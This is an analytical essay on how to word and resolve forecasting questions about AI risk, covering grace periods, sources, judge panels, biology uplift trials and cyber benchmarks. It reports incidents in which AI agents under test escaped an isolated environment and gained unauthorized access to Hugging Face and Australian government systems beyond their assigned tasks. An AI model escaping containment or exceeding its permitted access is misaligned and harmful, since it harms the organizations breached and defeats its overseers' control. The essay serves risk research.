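A question might ask whether an AI agent will gain unauthorized access to a government's non-public files between June 1 and August 31, 2026. A resolver who settled it on August 31 would have recorded No, even though the event had happened 74 days earlier and a record of it had been in OpenAI's files for 19 days. A forecaster who had said 80% would have received a Brier score of 0.64 instead of the 0.04 that the correct answer would have given.

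A grace period for late evidence helps if it is long enough. Two extra weeks would still have left the answer at No, because only OpenAI and some officials knew of the breach by September 14. Thirty days would have changed the answer to Yes, with six days to spare.

Manifold's question on loss of control has no grace period, since somebody must publicly document the incident by December 31, 2026. An incident that took as long to surface as this one, 98 days, would have to happen by September 24 to count. With a similar delay, the question would miss any incident in the last quarter, though it is supposed to cover the whole year. When a commenter raised the possibility of an incident being "uncovered later", the reply was that any incident in 2026 counts, which doesn't fit the written rule.

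A grace period of at least six months seems reasonable for cyber incidents, though it won't catch everything. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so a breach could come to light a year after it happened. Attacks that only a court can attribute will need longer still. To limit the wait, the resolver can settle a Yes as soon as the evidence is in and wait until the grace period ends only for a No. Forecasting should stop at the end of the period that the question covers, or people will be betting on news of events that have already happened.

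Late evidence can change the reported facts of an event as well as its date. OpenAI wrote in its September 10 email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A question about stolen credentials would have had a different answer two weeks later.

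(Time zones matter too. It was already June 19 in Australia when the agent got in, so a question with a deadline at midnight on June 18 would have needed to specify whose midnight.)

### Sources and the AI's part

The victim may not know about a breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The victim's own security team learned of it from an email, so a question that accepted only that team's findings would have depended on people who had not detected the breach themselves.

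Requiring an official to call an incident serious, as Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* does, is also risky. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach "low" on September 15, and a briefing for its minister repeated "low impact" three days later. After the story became public, Albanese spoke of "extreme concern" at a press conference. A resolver who had only the early documents would have reached a different answer from one who had seen the press conference.

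Incident databases are useful for finding cases, but the resolver should take the dates and facts from the documents behind them. Manifold's question on loss of control accepts such databases, but software writes some of their entries. The OECD, for example, labels the summaries in its incident monitor as AI-generated. One entry, OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dates the breach of the AI company Hugging Face to July 22, while Hugging Face's co-founder dates it to July 11–13. Another, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), covers the same breach and classes it as disruption of critical infrastructure. A resolver who counted entries would count this breach twice.

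The criteria should include a test of the AI's role that a resolver can apply. Manifold's $1 billion question uses a good one: the incident would not have happened without the AI. A writer who cares about loss of control should add that nobody told the system to do it. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* is stricter and counts only agents that company insiders activated, which would exclude an outside agent like the one that entered Hugging Face.

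### Accidents during testing, and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and that OpenAI disclosed its own part on July 21.

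The model was still being tested, as in the Medicare case, and many questions exclude models in testing. Manifold's question on restricted systems requires a deployed system, "not just a lab demo". Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* excludes testing equipment, and its cyber category covers AI "in production". The writers presumably wanted to exclude staged demonstrations and robots that crash on a test track, which is reasonable, but their wording would also have excluded the two most discussed AI incidents of the year. It is better to ask whose systems were harmed. A break-in at a fake company that the testers built harms no one, but if the company is real, it matters little that the model was being tested.

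For a typical question on an "AI-enabled cyberattack", a good example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It covered critical infrastructure in any of the 19 countries in the G20 and closed on July 1, 2026, with a final forecast of 4% from a crowd of 67. It resolved No the same day. The Medicare breach was then thirteen days old and still unknown to the public, though it would not have changed the answer:

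| Condition | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Happened before July 1, 2026 | Yes | No |
| Substantial use of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Attributed to a state actor | No | No |
| Critical infrastructure in a G20 country | Yes, as a government service | Doubtful |
| Measurable disruption | No, since shutdowns in defense don't count | Unclear |

The Hugging Face breach would not resolve this question Yes even if the deadline were moved to the end of the year. Removing the state condition would not change that, unless a repository of AI models counts as critical infrastructure and the break-in disrupted its operations. The Debrief (2026) reports that the agents gained access to several internal datasets and some credentials, but the rules exclude data breaches without operational disruption. A resolver who relied on the OECD's label could still have been persuaded that the breach met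 the infrastructure condition.

The phrase "AI-enabled cyberattack" also implies an attacker who uses AI as a tool. The Hugging Face intrusion had no human attacker, and the company said in its disclosure that an autonomous agent system had driven it "end to end". The 4% was not an estimate of the chance of a serious AI cyber incident. The RAND question would even have excluded the case that opens its background text, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work, because the campaign was espionage and disrupted nothing.

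The breach fits Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* much better. That question covers the years to 2033 and is about action without human guidance. OpenAI had told the models to hack something, but not Hugging Face. Most resolvers would probably say Yes.

### Smaller events on the way to larger ones

Unauthorized access is an example of a precursor, an event that is much less severe than a catastrophe but that people would expect to see more often as a catastrophe became more likely. Asking about precursors is a compromise between benchmark questions, which are answered quickly, and disaster questions, which are more relevant. Suppose the yearly chance of some precursor is either 10% or 50%. A year without one favors the lower figure by 0.9 to 0.5, so about five such years in a row would favor it by 20 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 between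 0.3% and 1.5%, which are also a factor of five apart, would take 247 years.

Forecasters can learn from their errors about precursors. On Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), 29 people put the chance of this happening before 2025 at 5%, and the answer was No. In November 2025, the 16 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) had a median of November 20, 2028, and gave a 25% chance that it would happen before April 8, 2027. If the title is read literally, the Medicare breach settled the question more than two years before the median. Sixteen people are a small sample, but they now know that their forecast was too late, and people forecasting a pandemic are unlikely to get that kind of feedback.

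A question about a precursor event stops being useful once the event has happened, much as a saturated test does. The writer then has to ask how many such events will occur, how large they will be or what will happen next. For instance, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm..."* follows the Hugging Face breach and is about whether the agents also took the weights of any OpenAI model, the numbers that make it work. The forecast was 7%, but as with developers' ratings, the outcome also depends on whether anyone confirms it in time.

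Counts of precursors have a worse problem, because they rise when people look harder. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its past evaluation runs after the Hugging Face disclosure and found three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Without the review, the count would have been zero. Reporting is also uneven. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, US congressman Suhas Subramanyam says he can't be sure that the Hugging Face breach was unprecedented, since companies report such incidents voluntarily. A question on the number of incidents should therefore be paired with one on how many runs the developers reviewed.

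The link to the larger harm is also a guess. An agent that wanders into a statistics portal while researching skin medicines is a sign of poor containment, but it is much less clear that such an incident makes a deliberate attack on a power grid more likely. A forecaster could accept every precursor and still reasonably deny that link.

### Judges instead of rules

IT-Online's account of what OpenAI's agents did at four Australian government bodies could support a count of one, two or three breaches. Services Australia was clearly breached. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the agents used credentials that a public tool sends to any browser, and received logs and configuration data. At the Victorian health department, they used an exposed access key, and it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare,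 they failed to get past access controls, and what they downloaded appears to have been public. A question writer would be unlikely to foresee these distinctions, and a rule that covered them all would be very hard to read.

Letting one word such as "significant" set the threshold doesn't work either. In *Pandemic series*, Anthony asked on Metaculus for the chance of a "significant" bioterror attack by 2025. The 132 forecasters ended at 50%, and the question was still unresolved in November 2025. Metaculus' *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto GPT be first reported* (2023) has the phrase "significant real-world harm" in its title. The median forecast was May 2024, and the question was still unresolved more than a year after that date. The harm may not have happened, but the wording makes that hard to tell.

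A panel of named judges can decide such cases. Metaculus' Resolution Council is one example. A panel works best if the writer appoints an odd number of people before the question opens, gives them a date to vote by, and has them publish their reasons. Three judges who each independently err 10% of the time produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. Judges who read the same news reports will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. The judges' instructions also affect the result. Manifold's question on restricted systems leaves borderline cases to its creator or moderators, with instructions to lean against "very ambiguous or thinly documented incidents", which tilts the answer towards No for incidents that a developer has kept quiet about.

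When a panel decides how a question resolves, forecasters are predicting the panel's judgment, which is easy to forget. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of more than 300 AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid) best matched AI progress. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but corrected the sentence after readers pointed out that panelists had not given a probability.

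The two numbers can be far apart. If p is the chance that progress is rapid, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in that case, and b the share that would choose it anyway, then

expected share = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

An expected share of 23% fits p = 16% if a = 90% and b = 10%, p = 4% if a = 90% and b = 20%, and p = 24% if a = 80% and b = 5%. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. With p = 16%, a = 90% and b = 10%, it is 23% under squared error, which the survey used, and 10% under absolute error. Few people would work this out during a survey, and one panelist later admitted answering the simpler question.

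The institute had a decent reason for asking about the panel, since it wanted an answer it could score in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true. The remedy is to ask forecasters for both the probability that the event will happen and the probability that most of the judges will say it did, and to score only the second.

### An event question in full

Here is a precursor question with these choices made.

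*How many organizations' computer systems will AI systems enter without authorization between January 1 and December 31, 2027, when nobody has told them to enter those systems?*

- *Event.* An AI system gains access to non-public files or functions belonging to an organization other than its developer or operator. Real systems count even if the AI was being tested, and simulated ones don't.
- *The AI's part.* An instruction to break into something else does not disqualify the case.
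- *Size.* There is no minimum damage. Each organization counts once, however many breaches it suffers.
- *Sources.* The developer, the victim or a national government must confirm the access publicly. Databases and unnamed sources don't count.
- *Dates.* The date of first access decides, in Coordinated Universal Time. The resolver accepts confirmations published by June 30, 2028.
- *Doubtful cases.* Three judges, named before the question opens, vote by July 31, 2028 on whether the access was unauthorized, and the majority decides.

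Under these rules, at least five organizations would count for 2026: Hugging Face, Services Australia and the three that Anthropic's models entered. The judges would have to rule on the New South Wales and Victorian cases. They might also have to decide whether to count the OpenAI customer whose computer, according to The Debrief, the agents hacked on the way to Hugging Face, since the rules don't specify whether one person with an account is an organization.

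## Whether a higher test score means more real help to an attacker

A question that counts break-ins can be answered only after the harm has begun. Test scores are available earlier, so people use them as warnings, but they are good warnings only if higher-scoring systems also give attackers more help. Biology has the best evidence on this, because researchers there have measured both models' scores on a virology test and how much models of the same generation helped beginners in a laboratory.

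### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that matched their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to forecast the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

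According to the chart captions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the 0.3% is unconditional, while the 1.5% assumes that AI reaches the threshold in the first quarter of 2026. The 0.3% therefore already includes whatever chance the experts gave to AI reaching the threshold, so it isn't the risk in a world without capable AI.

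If p is the chance of reaching the threshold by then, and x is the risk if AI doesn't, a consistent forecaster's numbers must satisfy

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × x.

Since x can't be negative, p can't be more than 20%, though this treats the medians as one person's answers, which they aren't. The 20% limit fits with most respondents' expectation that AI would match the top team only after 2030. The institute, working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

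Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the experts should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. Nobody seems to have asked the same people again, but the institute asked a similar group some months later, after o3's result was public. That group's median for 2028 was also 0.3%, even though its question included outbreaks with fewer deaths but $1 trillion in damage. The second group may simply have been less worried, but it is at least as likely that reaching the threshold looked less alarming once it had happened, because people could see that it hadn't changed much else. Anyone who quotes a conditional forecast should ask for a new one when the condition comes true.

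The median expert in the first group put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Oddly, that is slightly below the 1.5% for a good score on a written test, although the influenza scenario describes the dangerous ability itself. The two medians are probably too close to rank, but they suggest that many experts considered the test score nearly as good as a demonstration of that ability.

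### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring uplift from large language models (LLMs). Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025 they could attend 39 four-hour sessions, working alone and without instruction on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

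Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet, but language models were blocked. Both groups first took a four-hour course on using language models, and the staff who assessed the work didn't know who was in which group.

The team's preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with language models (5.2%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Three more successes in the language model group would have raised the ratio to 1.38.

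Other measures looked better for the models. On the task of growing human cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

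A question on whether the trial would "find uplift" could therefore have resolved either way:

| What counts as finding uplift | Answer |
|---|---|
| More people finish the core tasks with models | No, 5.2% against 6.6% |
| A significant difference on any one task, counting everybody | No, though growing cells came close (P = 0.059) |
| The same, counting only people who attended at least 35 sessions | Yes, 79.7% against 62.5% on growing cells (P = 0.025) |
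| A best estimate above 1 for a typical task | Yes, 1.42 |

Each of these readings has some merit, so a resolver who had to choose between them after the results were out would in effect be choosing the answer.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the medians. The last column divides the second figure by the first:

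| Group | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, but warn that the groups are small and the differences noisy. Their conclusion holds for the success rates, but the virologists' ratio was the closest to the result and nearly equals the 1.32 that the pooled analysis gives for the core tasks. The virologists overestimated the beginners more than they overestimated the models, although a ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed. Uplift compares two groups' success rates, so a platform that scores forecasts of each rate may reward people for knowing about beginners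 rather than about uplift.

The trial's designers made the same mistake. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and chose the number of participants accordingly.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty kept the same forecast, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The change was small given that the result surprised most of them, but it was reasonable. A trial of mid-2025 models isn't strong evidence about models in 2028, and outbreaks can also come from laboratory accidents or from people who need no help from AI.

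Forecasters also estimated the risk under several possible results of a repeat of the trial in 2026. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the model group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, against 5% with the internet only, and 1.3% if 50% did. A fivefold uplift would therefore roughly double their estimate of the risk, but they didn't expect an uplift that large. Their median forecast for the model group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

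### What the trial can and cannot show

The trial is fairly good evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025. Both the main result and the pooled estimate have an upper limit of 2.62, well short of the fivefold improvement that Anthropic treated as worrying in its own trial for Claude Opus 4. (That trial scored plans, so the comparison is loose.)

The trial is much weaker evidence against moderate uplift. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the true success rates were 6% and 12%, a trial would need about 280 people per group for an 80% chance of a significant result, by a standard calculation. That is nearly four times as many as took part.

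The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The organizers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and the participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. But the participants also faced limits that a real attacker might not. They could work for only four hours a day, and the rules barred them from studying at home. A determined person with a year to spare, or a person with some training, might get more out of a model, but the trial didn't test either case.

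Active Site's trial took place only once, which is its biggest limitation for a question writer. Finding out whether help rises with scores would require running the same trial on weaker and stronger models and comparing the uplift. Participants could choose among several models and switch between them, and GPT-5 became available partway through. The trial therefore shows that models with high scores gave beginners little help in 2025. Help could still rise steeply as scores rise further, or it could stay at the same level.

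### Why beginners got less than the score promised

Hong and colleagues suggest that tests like the virology one, in which experts write the questions in technical language, overstate what a beginner can get from a model. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. The participants' transcripts support this. In the task that required choosing the right materials, models often gave wrong answers. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

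Much of laboratory work is also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Forecasters who have never tried the task with a model may well overestimate its help in the same way as the second group.

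People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. The models may have been of little help, or people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

A study of written tasks, by contrast, found that AI models helped non-experts a great deal. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, gave non-experts ten tasks from eight biology test suites. People with access to several leading models consistently beat those limited to internet search, and were about four times as accurate overall. The models' refusals did little to stop them. But the models did better on their own than the people using them did, so users fail to get some of the models' ability even when the tasks involve no lab work.

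Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Mythos Preview that biologists with doctoral-level training wrote much better plans with the model than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable.

These newer results measure written work, and they make the gap between written and laboratory gains look wider. If the gain is fourfold in written work and somewhere between none and 2.6-fold in the laboratory, a score on written problems is a poor predictor of a beginner's laboratory success. It may better predict what a trained person gains, since a trained person can tell good advice from bad, but no large laboratory trial with experts has tested this. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models either.

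### Hacking tests and real systems

Tests in cybersecurity are closer to real attacks, because the model can do the work itself and can be tried on real software. But they usually lack an opponent. The UK's AI Security Institute has cautioned that the simulated networks in its tests have no active defenders. A model that crosses such a network shows that it can find and follow a path through it, but not whether defenders would have noticed and shut it out. Question writers therefore shouldn't present a question on these tests to forecasters as one about well-defended companies.

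Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares test scores with performance in practice for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. It separates finding software vulnerabilities from exploiting them, and the evidence differs between the two.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploiting weaknesses into one index and found the model around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Anthropic's analyses on real software supported this finding. Earlier comparisons had made the model look no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but some had used an early version of the model, and others had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. In this case, the earlier scores had understated the difference in ability between the two models.

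Epoch AI had no unsaturated test of finding weaknesses, so it looked at what happened in practice. Anthropic had given the model to companies so that they could secure their own software. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious weaknesses on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the companies may have searched harder, which makes the rise weaker evidence of a leap in ability than it looks.

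Evidence from curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, points that way. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one more, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

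A writer could easily have asked, "Will the number of serious software flaws on public record double by May 2026?" That question would have resolved Yes for those 21 organizations, largely because of a spending decision. A count of flaws per dollar, or a comparison of two models on the same software with the same budget, would have been more informative, though few companies publish either.

### Software work that passes a test

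The evidence on autonomy is the thinnest of the three and comes mostly from programming. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, quoting text written by ChatGPT, reports a METR finding that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to the same comment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon falls from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers judge the code. Because this account is second-hand and machine-written, a question should not rely on it without METR's own publication. If it is right, a score of 80% on that benchmark would correspond to about 40% of tasks done to a standard maintainers would accept.

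This discount may not carry over to harmful uses. Maintainers reject code for reasons that an attacker may not care about, such as style or ease of upkeep, and an attacker's program only has to work once. So the maintainers' standard probably understates how much a model could help with a break-in, though it may be about right for a system that has to keep itself running for weeks.

The AI Futures Project told a reader that its scenario had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, because the scenario came out before a METR trial that found AI tools slowed developers down. The project's estimate for late 2025 was about what it had previously believed for early 2025. It also said it wished it had better estimates of uplift, which are scarce even in programming, where measuring uplift doesn't require a special laboratory.

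### Turning scores into risk estimates

Some researchers have asked experts what a given score would mean for an attacker. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues did this with Cybench in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They considered a criminal group attacking a large company and looked at one step of the attack, creating working malware.

1. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step at 25% without AI.
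2. The team picked five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.
3. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its language model could solve.
4. They discussed their answers in two separate groups and then revised them.
5. The team fitted a curve through the final answers.

The estimates were 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a model that could solve every Cybench task. If the other steps of the attack stayed the same, the second range would multiply the expected damage by 1.6 to 2.6.

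Only seven experts finished the pilot, and the team removed two of them because they had misread the question. The workshop allowed 15 minutes per task and presented the tasks from easiest to hardest, an order that some participants felt had nudged their numbers upward. Several were also unsure whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. The same ambiguity made the survey question on Cybench hard to resolve.

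The most serious weakness was that the two groups disagreed about what the test measured. On the fourth task, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 60%, 55% and 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought that a model able to do such hard tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that competition puzzles are too tidy to resemble real operations, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The average of the two groups' estimates matches neither opinion, and more tests of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies instead.

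Since then, Mythos Preview has essentially saturated Cybench, so this method gives a risk of 40–65% for it and for every stronger model that follows.

In a larger study published in December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues modeled nine kinds of attack and related the models to Cybench and to BountyBench, a second test of hacking ability. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. In seven of the nine models, AI at the time raised the risk.

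Nine human experts made estimates for only one of the nine kinds of attack, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at scale. The models' estimates of uplift were often lower than the humans', and the difference grew with the difficulty of the tasks. The humans disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, which have no upper limit and affect the total as much as the chance of success does. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

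In biology, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) starts from an uplift trial instead of a written test, which avoids having to guess how test scores translate into practical ability. Righetti, who later became a senior author of the Active Site trial, estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if a trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if AI could also help plan an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

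Righetti's 90% range for the raised risk is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals his central estimate without AI. His result also looks quite different from the forecasts about a repeat of Active Site's trial, where a gap of 20 points between the groups only doubled the risk. His condition is stronger, since the people in his scenario can make the whole virus. His baseline also includes only lone attackers, while the forecasters' baseline includes laboratory accidents, which a chatbot for beginners would hardly affect. The increases are closer in absolute terms, at about 0.85 percentage points for Righetti and 0.4 for the forecasters.

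Question writers can use such estimates to choose thresholds. Somebody has worked out, at least roughly, what would follow from a 10-point gap in a trial, but few benchmark thresholds come with a similar estimate.

### A question settled by repeating the trial

A repeat of Active Site's trial could settle a forecasting question of its own:

*Will a randomized trial published by December 31, 2028 find that access to language models raises beginners' rate of success on Active Site's three core tasks by at least 10 percentage points?*

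- *Participants.* The trial assigns at least 150 people at random to two groups. Nobody has more than two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience.
- *Comparison.* One group has language models and the internet, and the other has the internet with language models blocked.
- *Models.* The first group can use leading models from at least two developers, all released within the six months before the trial starts, with their safeguards on biology switched off.
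- *Tasks.* The tasks, the pass marks and the time allowed are those of the 2025 trial. If the organizers change any of them, three judges named before the question opens decide whether the new version is at least as hard.
- *Measure.* The answer depends on the share of each group that completes all three tasks. People who drop out count as failures. Statistical significance, results on single tasks and later analyses don't matter.
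- *Source.* A paper or preprint counts. So does a signed statement from the organizers or their advisory board on whether the gap reached 10 points.
- *Several trials.* The first to publish decides.
- *No trial.* If no eligible trial has published by the deadline, the question is annulled.

The 10-point gap is there because ratios are unreliable when few people succeed. If each group has 77 people and a true success rate of 6%, the model group has about a one-in-five chance of getting at least twice as many successes by luck, but only about a 1% chance of getting a 10-point gap that way. On easy tasks, the ratio can't get large even if the model helps a lot. When 55% of people succeed without AI, as with growing cells, no model can raise the success rate by more than a factor of 1.8.

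This protection also means that the question can reliably detect only large uplift. If models really raised success from 5% to 25%, the question would resolve Yes more than 95% of the time with a trial of the same size. If they doubled it from 6% to 12%, it would resolve Yes only about 20% of the time. A No therefore doesn't rule out a doubling, and the background text should explain this.

This wording comes closest so far to measuring uplift, but it leaves out the same parts of a real attack as the original trial did.

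Results from such a trial arrive late. Active Site's participants finished on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated 180 days later, February 18, 2026. By then, the developers had replaced most of the models with stronger ones. At that pace, a trial would have to finish by early July 2028 to meet the 2028 deadline, and forecasters would learn at best about models from the first half of that year.

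Such a trial is also expensive. Participants in 2025 attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours of paid time in total. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, that is about $450,000, not counting the laboratory, staff and materials. A trial with 280 people per group would cost about $1.7 million in wages.

The trial may never happen, and if it does, an alarming result may be harder to publish than a reassuring one. Active Site's advisory board weighed the risks of publication before authorizing it. That is sensible, but such a review could bias the question if alarming results go unpublished and the question is annulled. The signed statement in the rules is meant for that situation, since a board could release one sentence without the methods. A companion question could ask whether anyone will preregister such a trial but not report a result within a year of its planned end.

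Forecasters would probably put the chance of Yes rather low, because their median forecast for the model group in 2030 was 11%, so we would learn more from asking about the success rate itself.

An organizer who can afford a third group could give it models from mid-2025. If the newer models helped beginners more than these did, by more than chance could explain, that result would be the first direct evidence in biology that beginners do better as models' test scores rise.

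## Choosing among the wordings and combining them

Few question writers can pay for a laboratory trial like Active Site's. Most have to choose among test scores, developers' statements and real-world events, and the right choice depends on how someone will use the forecast.

If a company's security team must install extra controls as soon as a developer rates a model at a certain level, the team should ask forecasters about that rating. The forecast will reflect the developer's caution and candor as well as the model's ability. For most purposes that is a defect, but the team's duty to act depends on all three.

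An agency that wants early warning needs the answer while there is still time to act. If hospitals take nine months to replace old software, a test-score question that closes in six months is useful, but a question that depends on a court's finding would be answered too late. The agency has to accept that the link between the score and an attack is partly a guess.

An insurer that sets premiums for cyber losses should ask about real-world events, because it wants the probability of a loss of a given size, regardless of how models perform on tests. We learn very little from a year without a disaster, but that hardly matters to the insurer, which uses the forecast rather than the eventual outcome.

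Identifying good forecasters takes hundreds of questions that resolve soon, and benchmarks are the most likely source. But people who forecast test scores well may not forecast criminals' behavior well, so they should also answer some questions about precursors.

### How much an answer is worth

A writer who wants a question's answer to change somebody's mind can estimate how much it would. A question's value of information is how much someone expects its answer to change their forecast on a more important question, often called the ultimate question.

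Suppose the ultimate question is whether an AI-enabled cyberattack will kill more than 10,000 people before 2035, and a forecaster puts the chance at 1.0%. Here are three questions that might settle sooner, with invented numbers:

| Question | Chance of Yes | Risk after Yes | Risk after No | Expected absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a model score 60% on a hacking test? | 90% | 1.05% | 0.55% | 0.09 points |
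| Will a model score 80% on the same test? | 50% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.30 points |
| Will an AI-enabled attack shut down a hospital network? | 5% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 0.76 points |

In each row, the two risks must average 1.0% when weighted by their chances. The last column gives the average size of the change in risk, weighted the same way. It is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09 percentage points for the 60% threshold and 0.05 × 7.6 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.76 for the event. By this measure, the event question is worth about eight times as much as the easy benchmark question, though it will probably resolve No.

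The sum simplifies to

expected absolute change = 2 × P(Yes) × P(No) × (risk after Yes − risk after No),

with the sign of the last term ignored. The product of the two chances is largest when both are 50%. Raising the threshold from 60% to 80% takes it from 0.09 to 0.25, which accounts for most of the improvement. The event question is still worth two and a half times as much, because its answers lead to such different risks.

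The more likely a Yes is, the less it can raise the estimated risk, which also matters when choosing a question. The risk after a Yes can't exceed the overall risk divided by the chance of a Yes. If the overall risk is 1.0%, the limit is 1.1% for a question that is 90% likely to resolve Yes, 2% for one that is 50% likely, and 20% for one that is 5% likely. When everyone expects a model to pass a threshold, a pass can't raise the estimated risk much, though it can be reassuring if no model passes.

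McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, measure the size of a move differently. If U is the ultimate question and c is a Yes on the earlier one, their value of information (VOI) is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U)),

where

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

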